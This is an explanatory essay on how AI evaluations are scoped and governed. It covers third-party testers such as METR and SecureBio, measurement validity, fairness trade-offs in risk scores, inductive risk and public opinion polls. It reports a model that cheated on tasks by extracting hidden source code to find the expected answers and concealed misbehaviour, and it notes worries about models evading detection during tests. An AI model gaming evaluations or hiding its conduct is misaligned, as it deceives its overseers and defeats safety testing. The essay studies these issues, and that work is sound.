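# Who chooses the properties AI systems are evaluated for, and how third-party evaluators are governed

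## The parties to an AI evaluation and what each one does

An AI evaluation is a test, or an organised review of evidence, meant to find out whether an artificial intelligence system has a particular property. The property can be a skill, such as writing working software; a danger, such as the ability to help someone make a virus; or fairness, such as whether a bank's loan software treats two groups of applicants alike. Companies evaluate the systems they build, and governments evaluate some of them too. Outside testers have also emerged, numbering a few dozen organisations worldwide according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a system, to whom, and with what safeguards. Before the testing starts, someone chooses what to test for and who will do it, and readers of the published results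 can easily miss those choices.

### One model, two sets of questions

In June 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was about to release a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One fear about such models is that one of them will become able to do AI research by itself, and that development will then move too fast for anyone to supervise. OpenAI covers this risk under the heading AI Self-Improvement in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities. Before the release, it gave access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do without human help.

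The tester chose the target property, meaning the feature of the system that an evaluation sets out to assess. METR (2026) looked at how far the model could get alone on software tasks, as a sign of whether it could automate AI research. It gave less attention to alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its makers intend) because it judged that the risk of catastrophic loss of control from current models is limited more by their capability than by their alignment. That judgement is defensible, but METR expects alignment to matter more as models improve, and it noted that this model cheated and concealed misbehaviour.

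To evaluate a property such as autonomy, an evaluator needs a measure, an observable quantity that stands in for it. METR uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had run on the same setup, which made its time horizon hard to measure. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, over twenty times as long and beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement.

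OpenAI set the threshold, the level at which a result triggers some action, and supplied part of the evidence METR used to decide whether the model had reached it. METR judged that the model fell short of the "Critical" level for AI Self-Improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR's own measure could not support that judgment, so it relied on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

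METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies such as OpenAI give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which usage is measured. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of the assessment before publication. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the staff would check for confidential material and not alter the conclusions, and that it changed no conclusion as a result of the review. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to mistake the assessment for "robust formal oversight".

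OpenAI was responsible for acting on the result, with some say for the US government. The company released the model to a limited set of organisations on 26 June, the same day METR published. At first, only users the White House had approved had access, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-5.6*. METR's finding did not oblige anyone to act. The journalist Shakeel Hashim had objected to the same arrangement one model earlier, in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, complaining that the companies were "making the final call on what and when to release".

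SecureBio is a nonprofit that examines how useful a model would be to someone planning a biological attack. For the tests in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI switched off its biological content filters. The model scored 68% on a benchmark of niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, about nine points above its predecessor, and it beat every human expert on each of four knowledge benchmarks. After the limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%. METR's post on the same model is fairly reassuring and does not include these findings.

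### Who the parties are

The developer, the organisation that builds and trains the model, has most of the power in an evaluation because it controls the model. It runs its own tests and decides when outsiders get access. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate it, but NPR reports that SecureBio got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, twenty or more are often necessary. More generally, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

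A deployer, such as a hospital or an insurer, uses a system that someone else built. Its interests differ from the developer's, which is easy to miss because the two use the same terms. Burden, Tešić and colleagues point out in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) that developers and regulators run "capability evaluations" to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while firms adopting AI use the same phrase for tests of whether it can automate a particular task.

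Third-party evaluators are organisations separate from both. Besides METR and SecureBio, the debates about them often involve Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research is a safety lab that looks for scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers to pursue its own goals. Transluce is a research nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1.

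Governments also test AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the summer of 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and AISI reported that the model trailed the leading closed American models.

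Some of the answers in the METR case change when the tester is a government body. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI published in December 2026. AISI had built its own measure, a simulated company network, with help from an American security firm and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The models' one objective was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the administrator account in the research part of the network. Both models did so in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The NCSC, a public body, then responded to the finding by urging British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

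AISI acknowledged that its network had no defenders responding to alarms, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than it had intended. Three months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already classed the model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, a category OpenAI had defined itself. A model can qualify in either of two ways, one of which is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

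Standards bodies write down agreed ways of working. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed to draft a general standard for AI testing and then hand it to the formal standards process, where NIST would have no more influence than an ordinary contributor. The draft would help organisations design tests for purposes they choose themselves. Government institutes do some of this work too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain and the United States, completed its first guidance for outside testers, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), in July 2026.

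Regulators can make evaluation compulsory. Burden and colleagues quote the EU's AI Act as requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. NPR reports that the Act recommends using outside evaluators for this but does not require it.

Evaluations also affect the public. About three in four Californians said in a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey that government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. But the people who use a model, or who are denied a loan because of one, have no contract with the evaluator and mostly see only what the other parties publish.

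### First, second and third party

In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own system. For example, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol received. In a second-party evaluation, the tester has a stake in using the product, such as a hospital testing a diagnostic model before buying it. A third-party evaluator is neither the developer nor a user of the system.

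These labels have that meaning in industries with a long history of inspection, but their use varies in AI. Some algorithm auditors count any tester under contract to the developer as a second party and reserve "third party" for those who work without the developer's involvement. By that definition, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was second-party, while its 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which METR lists under "no company involvement", was third-party.

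Developers use the term more broadly. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, applies "third-party assessment" to work that confirms a developer's claims, adds an independent method or supplies missing expertise. At a 2024 workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an OpenAI manager sorted the company's third-party evaluations into three forms, one of which included research that OpenAI had funded. Journalists and policymakers mostly use the term in this broader sense, for any organisation separate from the developer and deployer that tests a system or reviews evidence about it, regardless of who gave it access or paid for the work.

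### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Evaluation is the broadest of these terms. In SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, staff measured and described the model, which did not have to meet any outside requirement.

An auditor examines evidence and reports whether practice matches a stated rule or claim, which serves as the criterion. OpenAI, for instance, states that it monitors all tool-using work by Astra models inside the company and that the monitoring system pages a human when something looks wrong. An auditor would check the logs and the staff rota to establish whether that is true, which a benchmark score could not show. Brundage and colleagues want audits of this kind for the leading developers, with deep access to confidential material. They define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice in AI at the lowest. In 2026, six AI companies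 pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a commitment they could meet without an audit.

In certification, an outside body formally states that a system or organisation meets specified requirements. BSI, the British standards company, sells certification in many industries. In accreditation, an accreditor checks the certifier and recognises it as competent and impartial. A catalogue page for *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards committee CEN, lists certifiers with their accreditors, including BSI with the British accreditor UKAS and Bureau Veritas with the French accreditor COFRAC.

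No accreditation body has overseen the organisations that test the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues proposed an accreditation programme for frontier auditors in January 2026. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California has since passed a law setting up a registry of evaluators.

### Two questions that belong together

Whoever chooses the property an AI system is evaluated for also decides what the evaluator can be blamed for missing. That choice is therefore tied to how the evaluator is governed, meaning who selects it, pays it, gives it access and holds it to account, though people tend to treat the first as a matter of ethics and the second as administration. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for autonomous capability. If the model turned out to give worse medical advice to women than to men, nobody could fault METR, because checking for that was never its task. The same applies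 to SecureBio. Unless another party with the duty, access and power to act is checking the property, it falls into an oversight gap, even though every evaluator involved has done its job properly.

The terms of the work also influence the choice of property. METR worries that future models may behave well in tests only because they have learned to evade detection. It holds that no traditional evaluation before release can rule this out, because the tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A developer that offers only a few days with a nearly finished model therefore prevents evaluators from testing for this kind of evasion, whether or not it means to.

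## Why choosing what to test is a value judgement

An evaluation usually starts from a concern too vague to test, such as the fear that hospitals will overlook their sickest patients or that a chatbot will harm children. Someone has to turn the concern into a target property, choose a way to measure it, and set the threshold at which the measurement leads to action. Each step involves value judgements, even though the last two can seem purely technical.

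American health providers use software to pick patients with complex health problems for programmes that offer extra help. The concern is that the patients who would gain most will miss out. Developers chose need for care as the target property because they assumed the neediest patients would gain most. They could instead have targeted patients whose decline is easiest to prevent, which would have favoured different people. Need is hard to observe, so many developers used the cost of care as the measure and predicted future costs from past ones. But care for someone who struggles to see a doctor costs little, however ill they are. Patients get a place if they score above a threshold, and the choice of threshold determines how many sick people go without to keep the programme affordable.

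Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of these models and found that only 18% of the patients it picked out were Black. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not in similar health. This could have happened without anyone intending it. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use the case to argue that many of the harms researchers find in such software come from a mismatch between the property a developer means to measure and the quantity the software computes.

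### Whether a measure captures its property

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is named for. The term comes from the social sciences, where a "construct" is a property that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence or social class. Jacobs and Wallach pair construct validity with reliability, which requires only that a measure give similar results as long as the property has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. His teaching can hardly have changed that much. A reliable measure can still be invalid, just as a ruler with a missing inch gives the same wrong length every time.

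No single test establishes validity. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The results should look plausible. The measure should cover everything relevant to the property and nothing else. Arrests fail this check as a measure of crime, because police arrest some innocent people and never catch some guilty ones. The measure should agree with other well-supported measures, and it should not accidentally track a different property, as the cost of care tracked access to doctors. It should also help predict things related to the property and fit what researchers already know. The last aspect is the consequences of using the results. Some school districts used teachers' scores to decide whom to keep on, and teachers responded by teaching to the test.

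Agreement between measures is probably the easiest of these checks to misread. Two risk scores that both count arrests will agree and share the same error. AI evaluation can have the same problem because some evaluators use one language model to grade another's answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to that practice.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so someone has to decide whether a measure is valid enough for a given use. A measure that is good enough for a research paper may not be good enough to justify sacking a teacher.

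### Two notions of fairness that conflict

People disagree about what fairness is, even before they consider how to measure it. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica correctly found that COMPAS gave high-risk scores to Black defendants who did not reoffend nearly twice as often as to white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that high scores were equally accurate for both groups, because the same share of high-scoring defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

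For example, suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants each, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. In each group, a classifier flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
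| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the classifier misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B.

Better engineering would not remove the conflict, short of perfect prediction. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

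FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate, p, is the share of a group who will reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders the classifier misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. In a group of N people, the classifier makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags, and (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR). The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If the groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates have to differ.

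A developer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making the classifier worse in another way. If the classifier flags more people in group B until it wrongly flags 16 of the 80 non-reoffenders, matching group A's 20%, only half of group B's flags will be correct. A judge who reads every flag as an 80% chance of reoffending will then greatly overestimate the risk for those people. Alternatively, the developer can lower group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, but the classifier will then find only 10 of group A's 50 reoffenders instead of 40.

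Chouldechova analysed COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, a tool with equal PPV and equal FNR for both groups would wrongly flag Black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who did not. But the data counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the 12-point gap reflects policing, and the formula does not show how much.

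In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about three conditions for probability scores. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance in each group, people who will reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who will not reoffend. All three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those cases approximately holds. The theorem applies to scores from human officials as well as from software. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend which condition to give up.

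So it is possible to calculate what is lost under each notion of fairness, but not which loss is acceptable. A judge has good reason to want a score that means the same thing for everyone, but a defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to object that people in another group faced a quarter of the risk of being wrongly labelled. The harm done by a wrong flag also depends on how the score is used. Chouldechova analyses cases in which a high score brings a harsher penalty, but the US federal courts use a different score to direct support to high-risk people, and a wrong flag there may do little harm. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that these disputes are about values, and they object to conducting them in mathematical language because it shuts out the people with most at stake.

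### How much evidence is enough

Even when everyone agrees on the property and the measure, someone has to decide when the results are strong enough to act on. A well-known argument in the philosophy of science holds that this decision also needs a value judgement. Philosophers call it the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in moving from evidence to a conclusion. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues roughly as follows:

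1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make ethical value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner compares two factory tests. Before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, we need high confidence, because a mistake could kill people. We need much less confidence before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

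Suppose that missing a real danger is r times as bad as raising a false alarm, and that the probability of danger is p. The expected harm is p × r from doing nothing and 1 − p from acting, so acting is better whenever p is above 1/(1 + r). Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. The threshold is 28% at 2.6 and about 6% at 15. A defendant with a 20% chance of reoffending is therefore high-risk under the higher estimate but not the lower one, and more data about the defendant's past would not settle which estimate is right.

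Deciding how much evidence is enough to rule out a dangerous capability is also a value judgement. METR had only indirect evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level. A reader who thinks runaway AI research would be catastrophic could accept all of METR's figures and still want stronger evidence.

Rudner's argument concerns the final verdict, and Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, extends it to the earlier stages of research. Douglas's later *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* gives an example. In a study that ended in 1978, researchers exposed rats to three dose levels of the chemical dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer there was. Classifying the doubtful slides as cancerous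 makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation, while classifying them as healthy weakens protection. An industry-sponsored re-reading helped weaken Maine's water-quality standards.

METR faced a similar decision when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks. Nobody disputed what had happened in those runs, but the estimated time horizon changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR scored them. On Douglas's account, values can help set how much evidence a claim needs, but they cannot replace evidence.

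Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that scientists' job is to provide probabilities for hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Suppose tests on a sample suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A physician about to inoculate a child needs much more confidence in that than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will give one of them the wrong answer, and always using the strictest standard only makes the answer wrong for the vet. If the scientist gives both of them the probability, each can make their own decision. This model is attractive for AI evaluation because the same system can go to users with very different amounts at stake.

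Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so has judged the evidence for that figure to be good enough. Douglas knew of no critic who had answered this point, but Jeffrey does in the last paragraph of his paper, where he says that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He considers the objection one of the strongest against his view and concedes that such difficulties may be fatal to it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

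Douglas also makes a more practical objection that seems harder to answer. Epidemiologists often rely on death certificates, which are sometimes wrong, and for rare diseases such as soft-tissue sarcoma nobody knows the error rate well. Researchers cannot account for an unknown error rate in their final figure. METR's worry that a model may behave well only because it has learned to evade detection raises the same problem, since a tester with a few days' access has little basis for estimating how likely this is.

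Jeffrey's advice is still useful, within limits. When METR published three time horizons side by side and called none of them robust, it left readers freer to draw their own conclusions than if it had published a single number. But METR still chose the tasks and the three ways of scoring them.

### Systems without a natural target

COMPAS had a single task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes a system easier to evaluate. A developer trains such a system on examples with known outcomes, such as past borrowers and whether they repaid, and keeps some examples back to check its predictions. The evaluator knows what the system is for and what inputs it will receive, and another evaluator with the same data can repeat the test. The targets of these evaluations are not quite as "self-evident" as Wang and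 colleagues call them, since COMPAS's target is self-evident only once someone has decided to count arrests. But the developer has at least committed to an outcome that critics can challenge.

A general-purpose language model is trained to predict words in text, but hardly anyone wants it for that, so its training objective gives evaluators no target. Instead, they choose general properties, such as reasoning or bias, and write sets of questions as proxies for them. Wang and colleagues think the link between scores on these questions and performance on real tasks is often quite weak. The questions seldom resemble what people use the models for, and a different prompt or further training can change how a model behaves on what looks like the same task. The same model can also be used to screen job applicants and tell children stories, and it is hard to imagine a single measure that covers both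 unfair rejections and unsuitable stories.

For this reason they want regulators to focus mainly on particular uses, and to regulate models by their technical features only in narrow circumstances, such as when rules about use cannot practically address a severe risk. Focusing on uses narrows the choice of what to test but still leaves much of it open. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, describes a client in the car industry that feared an AI navigation assistant would distract drivers. No benchmark for this existed, so the evaluators had to invent a test. (Fathom campaigns for independent verification organisations, or IVOs, private bodies that government would license or designate to verify AI systems.)

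Chowdhury describes evaluation work as "translating words into code", which makes it sound more mechanical than it is. For example, driver distraction could mean looking away from the road for more than two seconds, braking late, or forgetting the destination, and an assistant might pass a test for one and fail a test for another. Whether an assistant distracts also depends on who is driving. Chowdhury says she works with the client "a hundred percent of the time" to define what counts as good, so the party paying for the evaluation helps define success.

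### Can legislators choose the ends and evaluators only measure?

If all these choices involve values, it is natural to want elected people to make them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this. Lawmakers would define which risks and uses require an evaluation, standards bodies would write the criteria, and independent verification organizations would carry out the tests without deciding which risks deserve regulation. Their findings would be "evidence, not verdicts", for regulators, courts and insurers to act on. This is much like Jeffrey's division of labour, with each role assigned to an institution, and it would stop a small group of specialists from setting public priorities by default.

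Suppose a legislature requires risk scores to be fair to two groups of defendants. An evaluator reports that flags are 80% correct in each group, but that the wrong-flag rates are 20% and 5%. Nobody can tell from the statute whether the tool has passed. The legislature could improve on this by writing a formula into the law, because it would then be making the choice itself, in public. But it would still have to leave doubtful cases to someone, and it cannot write a sensible formula for a property such as deceptiveness until researchers know how to measure it.

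Douglas considers a similar arrangement for science in general, in which outside overseers would make the value judgements for scientists. It could work only if the overseers followed the research at every stage and had the authority to change it. Also, often only the people doing the work can see where an error might arise. Before the first atomic test in 1945, several physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe worked out that the chance was small enough to disregard. A legislator would not have known to ask about that risk, and would have been just as unlikely to write a rule for a model that extracts hidden source code to find the expected answer.

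Legislators can choose the ends, but evaluators still make value judgements when they measure. The most useful parts of Kalkar and colleagues' proposal make those judgements visible. Before testing starts, the evaluator would record the question, the version of the system, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence needed, and would have to justify any later change to this plan. "Insufficient evidence" would be a legitimate result. Jacobs and Wallach similarly say that anyone who measures a contested property should state which understanding of it they are using.

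In the scheme Kalkar and colleagues describe, evaluators would also bid for work by submitting these plans, and an independent committee would oversee the choice. If two evaluators proposed different tests of distracted driving, the committee's choice between them would also decide how distraction is defined.

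## Public values as a source of what gets tested

If choosing which properties to test for means deciding which harms matter, the people exposed to those harms have a claim to take part in the choice. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI tested, but pollsters have seldom asked them what it should be tested for.

### Whose values

Public values are people's views about what their society should protect or allow, for everyone as well as for themselves. Consumer preferences are what people want for their own use, and the same person's values and preferences can conflict. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of US adults have used at least one major AI tool and 27% use AI every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a university place, parole or earlier medical treatment.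 About half, depending on the decision, would keep AI out altogether. A developer would therefore be wrong to take its usage figures as a sign of its customers' approval.

Experts judge what could go wrong, how likely it is and how to measure it, but they also have values, which may not be typical. Stanford's 2026 AI Index documents a widening gap between expert optimism and public anxiety, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026).

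Affected groups are the people a particular system makes decisions about, such as defendants with a COMPAS score. They often know how the system fails, but there may be too few of them for a national poll to capture their views well. If a harm falls on 2% of the population, a poll of 1,200 people will include about 24 affected people.

A government that can afford only one evaluation might have to choose between testing whether a chatbot could help someone start an epidemic and testing software that looks for fraud in unemployment claims. Such software has wrongly accused thousands of Americans, some of whom lost their homes.

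Consumer preferences are little help here. The chatbot's customers mostly want it to answer their questions, and a state agency, not the claimants, buys the fraud software. Experts can multiply the size of a harm by its probability. If the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic that kills a million people is 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and if it is 1 in a million, the expected toll is one. Nobody has good data for choosing between those figures, and even an agreed figure would not establish how many wrongful evictions are as bad as one death. Claimants would have good reason to choose the evaluation of the fraud software. Everyone is a potential victim of the epidemic, but no group has the experience to speak for its victims.

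In the magazine The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Kalkar and colleagues object that most American plans for independent verification organisations (IVOs) concentrate on catastrophic risk, which they consider an agenda defined by developers, at the expense of harms that already happen often. The best reply is that nobody can undo an epidemic, whereas a state can at least partly repay a wrongly accused claimant. Kalkar and colleagues accept some of this, since they want lawmakers to consider how severe and how reversible a harm is when deciding which systems need independent verification. The remaining disagreement, which more testing will not settle, is about how much extra weight an irreversible harm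 deserves.

### What the polls measure

Polls show broad public support for testing AI systems in general. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans support requiring AI developers to meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% oppose it. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults in late September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 adult Californians, who thought government should require companies to test their most advanced systems for safety. Jefferson Public Radio reports that three in four Californians wanted mandatory testing in Carnegie's 2026 survey, but gives neither the sample nor the exact question.

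A parent worried about chatbots that befriend children and a voter worried about bioweapons could both answer yes to all of these questions, because each can imagine the "safety" test they would like.

Pollsters who do specify the tests usually write the list themselves. In *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 respondents about a proposal to test AI programs before companies or agencies could use them for decisions in areas such as health care, banking and employment. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, and most found each of the ten convincing. Afterwards, 79% were in favour, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. This is good evidence that support holds after people hear the opposing arguments. But respondents could not add to or remove from the questionnaire's list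 of four things to test: compliance with regulations, compliance with professional best practice, privacy and security, and unintended bias.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, offered a very different list in a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. One question asked about government tests of the most advanced models that would "focus on national security risks", such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons (AI Policy Institute, 2026). The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports other questions from the survey, in which respondents chose between pairs of policies. The policy with required safeguards won all six times. Those safeguards were explicitly aimed at extreme risks, including AI that creates bioweapons or evades human control. Majorities approved both this list and the other organisation's, which included bias and privacy.

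In Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), based on 2,036 interviews, people rated 17 proposed guardrails one at a time, and all won majority support. Support ranged from 78% for keeping children safe online down to 64% for a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. An evaluator with a limited budget cannot learn from these ratings what to test first.

Poll questions are more informative when they include a trade-off. In Fathom's survey of 2,036 people in early 2026, support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). A pollster could similarly ask whether people would accept less testing for bioweapons in return for more testing of loan software.

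Quinnipiac came closer than most pollsters to asking for a ranking of AI risks. It asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Taken at face value, this favours tests like SecureBio's, which examine what a model would do for a malicious user, over tests of what a model can do alone. But the question was about worry, and respondents may know little about which danger is growing faster or which one existing tests already cover.

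Fathom's result on IVOs needs more caution than the others. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, 67% of Americans have a positive impression of the framework and 17% a negative one. Fathom also describes IVOs there as "a key component" of its own work, and its *Media & Research* page lists an open letter on the merits of SB 813, California's IVO bill. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, so it has no obvious financial stake in the result, but it does want a favorable one. That preference matters more when an idea is unfamiliar, and most respondents had presumably never heard of IVOs and could judge only the description they were given. Fathom's summary of the result omits the question, but it describes an IVO as "independent" and "expert-led", which few people would object to.

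The 67% figure is therefore weak evidence that people like IVOs as their supporters describe them, and it does not show that people would prefer IVOs to a government agency that runs its own tests. Kalkar and colleagues list it next to Quinnipiac's figure as a sign of public demand, but it deserves much less weight.

Even on the broader question of whom people trust, the answer seems to depend on what the sponsor asks. Fathom found that 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted technology companies and only 35% trusted the federal government. In the same season, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 adults who should determine the development of very advanced AI, and they put national regulators ahead of the companies. Both results may be right, because trusting an institution is different from thinking it should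 be in charge, but a legislator who saw only one of them would get a lopsided picture.

### Asking people for the content

A few organisations have asked the public what values AI systems should follow. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants cast about 38,000 votes online on short statements and contributed more than 1,100 statements of their own. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a constitution, a written list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic had written itself, but it put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution and compared them on tests that its own researchers,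 not the public, had chosen. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias and did about equally well in language and maths.

The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* describes a broader, two-phase consultation that the state modelled on digital democracy projects in Taiwan. From May 2026, any resident could sign up, describe how AI affected their work and the economy, and suggest what government should do. A smaller group, selected to reflect the state's workforce, would then discuss the ideas in live forums.

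*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the best-supported themes as holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. One participant suggested bias testing before models are released, and another wanted to make companies "open up their black box". The state had asked about jobs and the economy, but the leading themes went well beyond that, so participants do not always keep to the organiser's topic. People who sign up for a state website about AI are also unlikely to be typical Californians. Evaluators cannot turn a call for accountability into a test until someone decides which harms companies should answer for.

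Fathom also collected open answers in its 2025 survey and in four focus groups of Ohio and California voters. A third of those who answered in their own words were concerned about managing changes in the labour market. Others mentioned data breaches, misinformation and people losing the ability to think for themselves. These worries are reasonable, but some are hard to test for before a model is released. Evaluators can test in a laboratory whether a model leaks personal data, but job losses depend on what thousands of employers do with the model. METR's time horizon is probably the nearest existing measure, though METR uses it for a different purpose.

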